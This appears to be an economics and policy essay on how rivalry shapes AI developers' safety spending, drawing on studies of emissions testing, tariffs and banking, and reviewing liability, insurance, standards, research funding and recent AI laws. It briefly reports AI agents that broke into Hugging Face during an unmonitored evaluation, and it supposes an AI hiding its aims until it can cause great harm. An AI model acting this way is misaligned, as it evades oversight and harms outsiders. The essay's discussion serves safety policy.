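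The escape-competition argument predicts that a developer that loses its lead over a rival will spend more on safety that customers value, but not on safety that protects outsiders. Over the next year, for example, the first might rise from $100 million to $140 million while the second stays at $40 million. If capability spending and both kinds of safety spending all rose by 40%, growth in the company's size would be a simpler explanation. If spending to protect outsiders held up while profits fell, that would suggest the developer was acting out of conviction. If spending jumped at every developer covered by a new law and at no others, that would suggest the law caused the increase.

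A developer's own stake in avoiding incidents is the hardest motive to separate from the rest, because an incident that damages the developer's value also alarms its customers and staff. Knowing when each project began would help, since work that started before an incident can't be a response to it. For example, someone reading a summary published in August could easily mistake Anthropic's April security drive for a response to an incident that happened after the drive began.

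No leading developer is known to publish accounts showing how much it spends on safety research. Developers release only scattered figures, such as OpenAI's estimate of monitoring costs or the number of engineers Anthropic reassigned. Anthropic has promised Risk Reports every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals. These describe its precautions but don't have to include a budget. If either company listed on the stock market, it would have to report its total research spending, but American accounting rules wouldn't require it to show how much of that goes to safety.

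Data on customers would be just as useful. Developers know which businesses cancelled after the summer's incidents, which asked for stricter limits on their agents, and how many left because a safeguard blocked legitimate work. Publishing those figures, even as percentages, would provide better evidence of what buyers will pay for than another survey of their opinions.

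## Evidence from vehicle inspection, corporate responsibility and banking

Researchers can measure how competition affects outsiders in some older industries, where they have better data than AI developers publish. In vehicle inspection, customers prefer firms that overlook pollution.

### Emissions tests in New York

New York State requires drivers to have their cars tested for faults that increase pollution, and licenses private businesses such as repair shops, petrol stations and car dealers to do the tests. Drivers want their cars to pass because a failure means a repair bill, while the people who breathe the exhaust would prefer an honest test. The state fixes the fee at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so the businesses can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail.

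Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They measured competition by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. They compared pass rates for cars of the same make and model, adjusting for age, mileage, year and area.

On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points (plausible range about 0.04 to 0.14), turning roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until a station had five or six rivals.

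Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. A lost customer costs a station much more than the test fee, because many stations also do repairs. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate of over $2,200 a year for servicing one popular model, about half of which is typically gross profit. Stations faced a fairly low risk of punishment by the state, which revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 in 2010.

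Areas with many stations might have better-maintained cars, so the researchers looked for signs of cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, which leaves some of the car's self-checks incomplete. The rules tolerate two incomplete checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so erasing the codes works better on older cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones.

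Pass rates also didn't rise with nearby competition at stations that test only their owners' vehicles, or for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations. New stations responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. They had good reason to, since 40% closed within a year.

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove competition caused the leniency, because stations choose where to open. Still, it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all of these comparisons. Their estimate of the damage is less secure. They calculate that nearby rivals led to at least 39,000 extra passes over four years, which might add as much pollution as a million more cars if each wrongly passed car pollutes about 20 times as much as the average one. Some may pollute less than that, because the computerised test can flag faults before they become severe.

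### Does competition wear down ethics?

For a station, failing a dirty car is a costly safeguard. Economists disagree about how generally competition discourages this kind of restraint.

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, considers practices such as child labour, corruption and manipulated company accounts. When unethical conduct cuts costs, competition drives down prices and the incomes of business owners, who then spend less on behaving ethically, like the baker who could afford a chimney filter during the truce but not during the price war. Shleifer also suggests that competition could be good for ethics in the long run, because it promotes growth and richer people will pay more for ethical conduct. But later improvements would not undo any irreversible harm caused in the meantime.

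Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, are more optimistic. They prove that intense competition doesn't crowd out the ethics of profitable suppliers who judge their actions by the consequences. In an earlier draft (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2022), they describe the usual worry that competition gives every supplier the excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will".

The two-firm model used earlier for costly safeguards gives some intuition for this. Suppose a safeguard makes one firm's product worth 0.03 less to buyers (an illustrative figure). The firm loses about 0.01 in profit whether rivalry is weaker (t = 1) or stronger (t = 0.25). Stronger rivalry makes more customers leave, but the firm earns less from each of them, so the total loss is nearly the same.

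If a regulator fixes the price, each customer is worth the same to a firm however many rivals it has, so a safeguard that drives customers away becomes more expensive as rivalry gets stronger. The fixed fee may be part of the reason competition corrupted emissions testing, although stations could still compete on the price of repairs. AI developers set their own prices, so competition may put less pressure on them to drop small safeguards.

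Dewatripont and Tirole's result also has an important exception, which is that competition may force highly ethical suppliers and non-profits to lower their standards. A firm that already spends most of its profit on protecting outsiders can lose little more before it must close. The new stations in New York were also close to failing, although nothing suggests they were especially ethical.

Thanassoulis (2022) adds that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. A developer deciding how strictly to block misuse by strangers probably has a weaker emotional response than a factory owner who sees a child at work.

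### American firms after tariff cuts

Competition may encourage good conduct when customers or employees reward it. Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, tested this using 34 large cuts in American import tariffs that took effect from 1992. On average, the cuts lowered the tariff from 2.6% to 1.3%, which made it easier for foreign manufacturers to undercut American ones. She matched 254 affected firms with 254 similar firms whose industries had no large cut, and compared how both groups changed over the following three years.

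She measured corporate social responsibility, meaning what a firm does for society beyond its legal duties, using data from the ratings firm KLD. KLD lists each company's "strengths", such as good employee benefits or environmental programmes. The affected firms gained 0.3 to 0.4 more strengths than the comparison firms, an increase of 18–23% on their starting average of 1.75. The table shows who benefited, with ranges based on the standard errors.

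| Group | Extra strengths after a tariff cut | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 0.173 | 0.08 to 0.27 |
| Customers | 0.134 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
| Environment | 0.057 | 0.00 to 0.11 |
| Society at large | 0.001 | −0.08 to 0.09 |

More than four fifths of the increase went to employees and customers, and almost none to society at large. The effect was about twice as large in industries that sell to consumers as in those that sell to other businesses. Both results fit the idea that firms use good conduct to escape competition and so direct it at people who can reward them directly.

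The tariff cuts make this stronger evidence of causation than a simple comparison of industries, though Flammer cautions that the results don't establish why firms responded. Consumer industries, for example, may have faced cheaper foreign rivals. The sample was mainly large and mid-sized listed companies. The most serious limit for judging external harm is that Flammer counted only the strengths KLD recorded. She left out its separate list of concerns because research suggests that combining the two gives a poor measure. A firm could therefore score higher for a recycling programme even if its factories polluted more.

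### Competition and pollution

Fernández-Kranz and Santaló (2010), in *When Necessity Becomes a Virtue*, found that firms in more competitive industries polluted less and had better social ratings. The ratings improved when imports took a larger share of the market. In an earlier draft with the same title, Fernandez and Santaló used import tariffs to help isolate the effect of competition on ratings.

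The draft's evidence on pollution comes from comparing industries by concentration, the extent to which a few firms dominate sales. Flammer criticises this method because other characteristics of an industry may affect both its concentration and its conduct. For instance, steelmaking needs huge plants, so it might have few firms and a lot of pollution even if neither caused the other.

Fernández-Kranz and Santaló also found that social ratings varied more between firms in competitive industries. They think this suggests that firms choose responsibility strategically, since some try to stand out by being responsible and others don't. In AI, a wider spread could be dangerous even if the average improved, because one careless developer might cause a catastrophe.

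Duanmu, Bu and Pittman (2018), in *Does Market Competition Dampen Environmental Performance?*, found the opposite effect in China. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001 and cut its tariffs, which increased foreign competition most in industries that had been heavily protected. The researchers followed manufacturers in Jiangsu, a rich province, from 2000 to 2005. A government programme publicly rated each one from green (best) to black (worst), based mainly on whether it met pollution limits.

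Before 2002, ratings moved similarly in high-tariff and low-tariff industries. Afterwards they fell much further in high-tariff industries. The estimated effect was −0.019 rating points per unit of the original tariff. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055) and appeared only when the researchers allowed each city its own trend.

They describe this as a fall of about 0.76 on the five-point scale for a one-standard-deviation increase in competition. That seems far too large. If they measured tariffs in percentage points, a fall of 0.76 would require a 40-point difference in tariffs. The evidence therefore suggests a decline, but the size of the decline is very uncertain. The sample also leaned towards larger manufacturers, because the researchers lacked financial data on many smaller ones.

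The decline was worse among firms that competed on low costs and milder among those that tried to make their products distinctive. Firms that sell on price can't easily pass on the cost of pollution controls to customers.

### Can buyers see the harm, and do they care?

These studies' results differ partly because buyers can see some improvements more easily than others. In Flammer's sample, the largest improvements were for employees and customers, who notice how a firm treats them. People far from a factory find it harder to know how much it pollutes, and Duanmu and colleagues cite a lack of reliable information as one reason buyers don't pay more for greener products.

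But visibility can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese ratings were public, so a buyer could in principle have found out that a factory was breaking pollution limits. Duanmu and colleagues argue that consumers in China at the time cared mostly about price and what the product did, and that weak brand protection made it harder to profit from a good reputation. Chinese firms could also compete with foreign ones on cost, while American firms often couldn't and so had more reason to stand out in other ways.

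Other studies suggest that public attitudes matter. *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2020) used company data from 2002 to 2015 and competition laws in 48 countries, and found that stricter laws led firms to do more for society. According to a summary by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2020), the effect was about twice as large in countries with above-median scores for social norms as in the full sample. The car-patent study found that competition did more for clean technology where people cared more about the environment.

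Duanmu and colleagues also cite two American studies that fit this pattern. Declerck and M'Zali linked competition with what firms do for shareholders and employees but not for other groups, while Fisman, Heal and Nair found no statistically significant link with corporate philanthropy. (Flammer reads both papers more favourably, as finding a positive link between competition and social responsibility.)

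The measures also differ, as KLD's strengths reward new initiatives while the Chinese ratings mostly penalise pollution above the limits. Competition could increase both initiatives and pollution. Similarly, an AI developer might publish more safety research while weakening a safeguard that its customers dislike.

### Banks with less to lose

The own-stake argument predicts that competition makes firms less careful by leaving them with less to lose, and banking is a long-standing example. A bank that fails loses its licence, which is worth more when competition is limited. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that growing competition had reduced the value of American bank licences. Banks with less to lose then made riskier investments and held less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first.

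Deposit insurance made risk more attractive to banks. The government charged them the same rate however risky they were, and savers with insured deposits had little reason to check how a bank used their money.

Suppose a bank can take a gamble with a 50% chance of earning £40 million and a 50% chance of bankruptcy, and an insurer repays the depositors if the bank fails (all figures are illustrative). A bank whose licence is worth £100 million would lose £30 million on average by gambling. If competition reduces the licence's value to £20 million, the bank would gain £10 million on average, so it gambles. When the gamble fails, the insurer bears the rest of the loss.

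Keeley's theory could explain why deposit insurance seemed to work well for most of 50 years before serious problems appeared in the early 1980s. An earlier version of the paper, Keeley (1988), tested it with data on 85 large American bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Inflation and interest rates also swung sharply in those years, which could have weakened banks regardless of competition. Research on whether banks with less valuable licences take more risks has produced mixed results.

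Competition can also make banks safer by lowering the interest borrowers pay. A business that earns £80,000 a year can't pay 9% interest on a £1 million loan, but it can pay 6%. If competition brings the rate down to 6%, the bank charges less interest but is more likely to be repaid. In later models, the effect of competition also depends on how the government insures deposits.

AI developers have no deposit insurance, but like Keeley's banks they can't lose more than they own. Competition may not leave them with less to lose, though. In a fast-growing industry, each developer could become more valuable every year even as competition reduced its profit on each sale.

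### How closely these industries resemble AI

| Industry | Who is harmed | What the buyer sees | Which way rivalry pushed | Resemblance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests in New York | People who breathe the exhaust | Whether the car passes | Towards wrongful passes | Close for safeguards that block what customers ask for, but AI prices aren't fixed |
| American manufacturers after tariff cuts | Employees, customers and the public, when firms neglect them | The product and the firm's reputation | Towards more initiatives, mostly for employees and customers | Fairly close for customer-valued safety work, weak for external harm |
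| Manufacturers in Jiangsu | People exposed to the pollution | Price, the product and, if they look, a public rating | Probably towards more pollution | Fairly close for harms buyers ignore, but AI developers compete on quality as well as cost |
| American banks | The deposit insurer, and possibly taxpayers | Little, as insurance removes the reason to look | Towards more risk in theory, with mixed evidence | Useful for the own-stake argument, but AI has no deposit insurance |

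None of these cases is a good guide to a catastrophe that would destroy every firm in the industry. A station that passes dirty cars doesn't put its rivals out of business, and its owner breathes only a tiny part of the extra pollution. The studies show how competition changes firms' conduct but don't measure research, so they bear more directly on whether a developer keeps a costly safeguard than on whether it pays for research into misaligned goals.

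The New York stations may resemble outside testers of AI models more closely than they resemble developers. A developer that pays for its own tests can switch to a more lenient tester, much as a driver can switch stations. Bennett and colleagues cite a similar problem in finance, where Becker and Milbourn found that bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market. Bond issuers pay for the ratings, and investors rely on them.

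## Choosing policy and funding for each kind of safety work

A remedy has to fit the reason a developer does too little safety work. For example, New York could stop drivers from shopping around for a lenient emissions test by assigning each car to a station at random. That would not get a baker to install a chimney filter, because the baker loses nothing by leaving it out.

| Why the developer does too little | Remedy to consider | Where the remedy is weak |
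|---|---|---|
| Buyers can't see which model is safer | Independent testing and published results | Faults that testers haven't thought of |
| Outsiders bear the harm | Liability, insurance and minimum standards | Harm larger than the developer could pay for, or hard to trace to it |
| Rivals can use the findings for free | Public or charitable funding | Money for work the developer would have done anyway |
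| Every month of delay helps a rival | A limit on speed that binds every developer | Secret breaches and foreign rivals |

### Testing that buyers can use

Independent testing works best for faults that buyers would pay to avoid if they could see them. For example, a business that runs 10,000 tasks can't tell an agent that destroys data once in 100,000 tasks from one that does so once in 200,000. A tester who ran each agent through two million tasks would expect about 20 failures from the first and 10 from the second, and would rank them correctly about 95% of the time (illustrative figures). If 200 businesses of that size used each agent and pooled their failure records, they would have the same evidence without running tests.

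The tester also needs a reason to be honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The equivalent for AI would be a levy on developers that pays for testing, with a regulator choosing the testers.

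Honest test results won't make customers pay for protection they don't want. For example, a published score for blocking bioweapon requests does little to win sales, though it can still embarrass a developer or help a victim in court.

### Making the developer pay for the harm

Liability makes a developer pay for some or all of the harm it causes to others. Suppose a safety project costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster by half a percentage point (all figures here are illustrative). The project is worth $50 million to society and to a developer that would have to pay for the whole disaster, so that developer funds it. If the developer would have to pay for only 20% of the harm, the project is worth $10 million to it and it breaks even. If its share would be less than 20%, it doesn't fund the project.

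A company can't pay out more than it has. If the developer can lose no more than $1 billion, the project is worth at most $5 million to it, so it declines even if the law holds it liable for all the harm. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof".

Rivalry can tighten this limit by reducing the developer's value. A developer worth $3 billion gains $15 million from the project and funds it. If a price war cuts its value to $1.5 billion, it gains $7.5 million and declines, although the danger and the law have not changed. Liability therefore gives the weakest incentive to developers with little to lose, which may include those that have fallen behind.

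The leading developers are worth far more than $10 billion, so the limit matters for them only in larger disasters, such as the $10 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example.

The kind of liability also affects a developer's incentive to do safety research. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts usually ask whether it used the precautions available at the time, seldom whether it should have invented a better one. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful, so it gains from research that makes a new precaution possible. Under either rule, victims have to show that the developer's model caused the harm, which is hard if an attacker used several models or hid which one he used.

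Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts address the judgment-proof problem with punitive damages. When a small accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one, courts would add damages for the larger risk. Suppose the fault behind the $10 billion disaster also has a 10% chance of causing a $20 million accident, and the project would remove that chance. A developer that can lose only $1 billion gains $7 million from the project, which is still less than the project costs. If a court would add $100 million in punitive damages after the small accident, the gain rises to $17 million and the developer funds the project. This works only if the same fault causes small accidents first. A system that hid its aims until it could do great damage might cause no small accident for courts to punish.

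One case suggests that legal pressure can make a developer act on safety when its customers don't demand it. From late December 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced sexualised images of real people on request, including children. *Why AI safety should be for profit*, a LessWrong post, puts the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million in nine days. The users wanted the pictures and the victims were outsiders, so blocking them would have been costly for xAI. According to the post, xAI first answered the press with an automated insult, and its later actions were entirely due to financial and legal pressure. It is hard to establish that this pressure was the only cause, because public disgust grew at the same time and the post collects cases that support its argument.

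### Insurance and the limits of what a company can pay

If the law required the developer to insure against the full $10 billion, an insurer would charge it for the whole risk. The project would then cut the fair premium by $50 million, so the developer would fund the project even if the company were worth only $1 billion. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company that can't lose more than $1 billion has little reason to buy cover for the rest.

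The insurer must also be able to tell that the project reduced the risk. Insurers price car insurance using millions of past claims, but they have no such record for AI disasters. Some already exclude AI losses from ordinary policies. No private insurer could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe.

American nuclear power offers a partial model. Each reactor owner buys private insurance and must also pay into a shared fund if an accident at any reactor costs more than that insurance covers. One owner's carelessness can therefore cost all the others money. Since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners have also inspected one another's plants through an industry institute. However, the law that set up this insurance system caps what the industry pays in total, so the public would bear the remaining cost of the worst accidents. Reactor owners also compete much less than AI developers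 do, which probably makes it easier for them to let each other inspect their plants.

### Minimum standards for costly safeguards

Minimum standards suit costly safeguards. In the two-firm model, a developer that adopts a safeguard alone loses customers, but if both adopt it, each earns the same profit as before. A rule that requires both to adopt it prevents that loss of customers, and it can take effect before a disaster happens.

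It is difficult to decide which developers a safety rule should cover. If the rule exempts small developers, customers who dislike the required safeguard can switch to one of them. If it covers every developer, the cost of complying may keep newcomers out and reduce competition among the firms that remain. One compromise is to base coverage on what a model can do, since a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's.

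Standards can also be too weak or apply to the wrong company. In Laufer and colleagues' theoretical model, a weak rule that covers only the specialist adapting an AI model can lower safety, though it doesn't in Tsoy's.

Fines are another way to reduce ordinary accidents. In Tsoy's model, they make each accident more expensive for the firms that use an AI model. If accidents are inversely proportional to the amount of safety data (β = 1), doubling the cost of an accident leads firms to aim for 41% more data and cuts accidents by 29%. If the provider supplies all the data and ρ is 0.5, the cut is only 21%, because the provider's data is less relevant to each firm's work. Fines also reduce profits, so some firms may adopt AI more slowly. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which is a strong assumption when firms can hide faults.

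### Paying for research that spreads

Fines and standards push developers to adopt precautions that already exist. New methods are harder to encourage this way, because a published finding also helps rivals that paid nothing for it. A government or charity can pay for the research directly and require the researchers to publish it. In 2025, for example, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with £15 million for work on keeping advanced AI under control.

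Funders could also subsidise a developer's own project. In the liability example, the developer worth $1 billion gains $5 million from a project that costs $10 million, so a grant of slightly over $5 million would persuade it to go ahead and bring society $50 million. A developer that gains $15 million from the same project would go ahead without the grant. Developers know more than funders about what a project is worth to them, and every developer has a reason to say it needs the grant.

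### Would companies have done it anyway?

In September 2026 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, extended this worry to outside safety funding in general. It assumes that a company spends on safety until the last dollar earns as much there as it would in capability research. If someone outside does the same work, the company spends less on it. Suppose, for example, that a company plans to spend $100 million on stopping its agents from taking harmful actions, and a charity pays for $10 million of equivalent research. The company then needs to spend only $90 million, and it probably puts most of the savings into developing capabilities faster.

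Publishing the research can free even more money. If three developers would each have spent $10 million on the same fix, and the charity develops and publishes it for $10 million, the developers save $30 million in total. Society pays for the discovery once instead of three times, but the developers decide how to use their savings.

The post describes a second, slower mechanism that works like a thermostat. Incidents worry companies and governments, which then put more effort into safety. This reduces incidents, so the worry fades. Outside safety work that prevents visible incidents may therefore replace effort that those incidents would have prompted. The post argues that the Hugging Face break-in made both mechanisms much more important by raising what companies will spend on safety for commercial reasons.

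Tsoy's model contains a similar displacement, although Tsoy doesn't present it that way. In the earlier example with ten firms, if a government paid half of the provider's data costs, the provider would buy as much data as is best for the industry. Each firm would then buy less of its own, so the firms would save money but their products would be no safer. A subsidy to the provider makes the products safer only when it is large enough to take the firms past their own target.

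Several replies limit the argument:

- Companies don't always do the work that would pay. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to prevent the break-in and hadn't monitored the agents that carried it out.
- Outside researchers may do the work better. The post itself says that people who care about catastrophe are less likely to settle for improving a test score while hiding the underlying problem.
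- Work on today's models trains people and teaches lessons that may carry over to more dangerous ones.
- Outside research can raise the legal minimum. If a charity pays to develop a better safeguard and a regulator then requires it, developers have to spend more.

The argument is also weaker for work that has little commercial value. On *ceselder's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, one participant says alignment is probably the biggest obstacle to selling AI agents, so work on it is useful to companies today. Another agrees only in part, and doubts that research on interpretability or on preventing AI systems from scheming makes anyone's product more profitable. Their disagreement matches the distinction between safety work that customers value and safety work that prevents harm to others.

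Suppose, for illustration, that a company would have done 80% of one project and 10% of another without a grant. A $10 million grant would add $2 million of new work to the first project or $9 million to the second, so the first would have to do more than 4.5 times as much good per dollar of work to be the better grant. The post suggests asking whether a company would probably have produced the work itself within a couple of months.

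It favors ambitious alignment research, political advocacy and ways to verify treaties. It concedes that technology companies would respond to more advocacy by lobbying harder, but predicts that this would cost them a lot and would not cancel the effect of the advocacy.

The post also suggests, more troublingly, that companies probably shouldn't use some techniques for containing untrustworthy AI while systems are too weak to take over, because serious incidents might lead governments to act. Other people would suffer those incidents, and the post acknowledges that nobody knows when systems will become strong enough to take over, and that it could be soon. A funder can accept the argument about displaced spending without accepting this one.

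*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the same forum, considers a developer that responds to safety research by building more dangerous systems. In one special case, the developer's leaders consider a world without AI as bad as a catastrophe. For example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is a model's capability divided by the amount of safety work, and the developer values survival in proportion to capability. The developer will always choose a capability equal to half the amount of safety work, so the risk stays at 50% no matter how much safety work is done. Few people hold such an extreme preference, and in Gan's model developers cancel only about a quarter to a third of the benefit of safety work.

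Money from one funder can also attract money from another. Coefficient Giving, the large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, says that it and its partner Good Ventures supply a large share of philanthropic funding for AI safety. Many of its main grantees want most of their money to come from elsewhere, so a dollar from another donor can lead Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. The grantee then gains twice as much, but the field may not, because Good Ventures might otherwise have given its dollar to another safety project. Coefficient Giving's point about its own blind spots may be the better reason to want more donors.

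### A limit on speed

None of these measures removes the reward for getting ahead. Suppose a regulator made every developer use 25% of its computing power for safety research, up from 5%. In Gan's model, developers would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, leaving none for customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. If developers also faced a common limit on capability research, it would fall to about 4%.

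A spending rule also gives companies a reason to relabel work. If developers had to use 25% of their computing power for safety research, they would label as much capability research as they could as safety. Regulators would then have to settle the same disputes over what counts as safety research that make safety budgets hard to measure now.

A limit on speed can help without being extreme. In an invented scenario with three developers, Gan finds that limiting each one's capability research to 10% of computing power would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 52%. If only one developer complied, the probability would be 68%. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than a year, the best limit would be 7.7% and the probability would be 47%. Because the scenario is invented, the comparison between one company's restraint and a common rule is more useful than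 any single percentage.

The limit is hard to enforce. A developer that secretly speeds up while everyone else obeys gains just as much of an advantage as before, so regulators would have to monitor computing power closely. A national rule also wouldn't cover foreign developers. And Gan's best pace maximises only the developers' joint value. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which is a reason to move more slowly, and the benefits customers would have to wait for, which are a reason to move faster.

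### What the new laws reach

The main measures of 2025 and 2026 mostly deal with external harm.

| Measure | What it asks of the largest developers | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Test models, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
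| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, tell the state about catastrophic risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Run internal controls, check them, hire an outside auditor, report to a board committee | None |

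The EU rules have the largest fines. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. If it skipped a €10 million project that the law required and had a one in ten chance of being caught, its expected fine would be up to €60 million, compared with $0.3 million under New York's highest penalty. The American laws therefore rely more on embarrassment and on what a published plan might reveal in court.

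Fines of this kind also avoid the judgment-proof problem, since a company can pay 3% of its turnover without going bankrupt. But the EU rules require testing that reflects the state of the art, so they encourage developers to adopt known methods more than to look for new ones. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on models that OpenAI didn't intend to release. California's law comes closer to covering such cases because it applies to internal use.

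The main duties in both state laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares newcomers a burden, but a small company with a dangerous model could escape most of the rules. The incident reports these laws require concern catastrophic risks, so businesses can't use them to compare how often AI agents mistakenly delete files.

More state measures followed in 2026, with SB 315 in Illinois and laws on auditing in California. An audit requirement protects outsiders only if the auditor can fail the company that hired it without putting its own business at risk, and if failing the audit has consequences for the company.

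The White House accord has its own audit layer. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, it aims to give companies, customers and the public more confidence in advanced AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which covers biological, chemical and cybersecurity dangers. It also commits each company to ensuring that its models don't hack into systems "in unintended ways", which would have covered the July break-in.

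Under the accord, an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls that worked as it intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and has no government-appointed auditor. Gan adds that companies don't have to publish the results, so customers can't use the audits to compare developers. The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, and in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

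These audits may still do some good inside companies. An internal team responsible for checking controls might have noticed that nobody was monitoring the agents in OpenAI's evaluation, and a board committee could then have asked why. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Doing so would make the audits compulsory, but not public or stricter.

### When safety is the argument for competing less

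A merger or an agreement to compete less would remove the pressure behind safety work that customers value, and it might not make developers more careful about outsiders. In the car model, moving from a price war to full collusion halves the research that buyers value and leaves research that no buyer pays for at zero.

The own-stake argument does support a merger in one way, because a monopolist may pay for research that no competing firm would fund alone. But competing firms could split the cost and publish the result while still competing for customers. A regulator considering the safety case for a merger can ask why a shared research project wouldn't be enough.

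Agreements between rivals can also hold safety back. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for colluding with Daimler on systems that clean diesel exhaust. The companies had the technology to clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, and they agreed not to compete on it. AI developers that met to settle how much testing is enough could similarly agree not to do more, even if they began with good intentions.

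American law leaves room for narrower cooperation. Gan cites Justice Department guidance on joint research and standard-setting, under which officials weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it outright. Gan suggests treating safety standards and limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but warns that the model doesn't prove an antitrust exemption would be harmless. The two kinds of agreement are hard to separate because slowing research also delays the products that would have come from it. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring's view that this may raise antitrust concerns.

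Companies could share incident reports, test methods and safety findings with less risk of collusion if they didn't discuss prices or launch dates. Any standard they agree on should be a minimum that each is free to exceed. A limit on speed is a maximum, so a government should set it, since a government can answer to voters for the delay and stop the companies from using it to raise prices.
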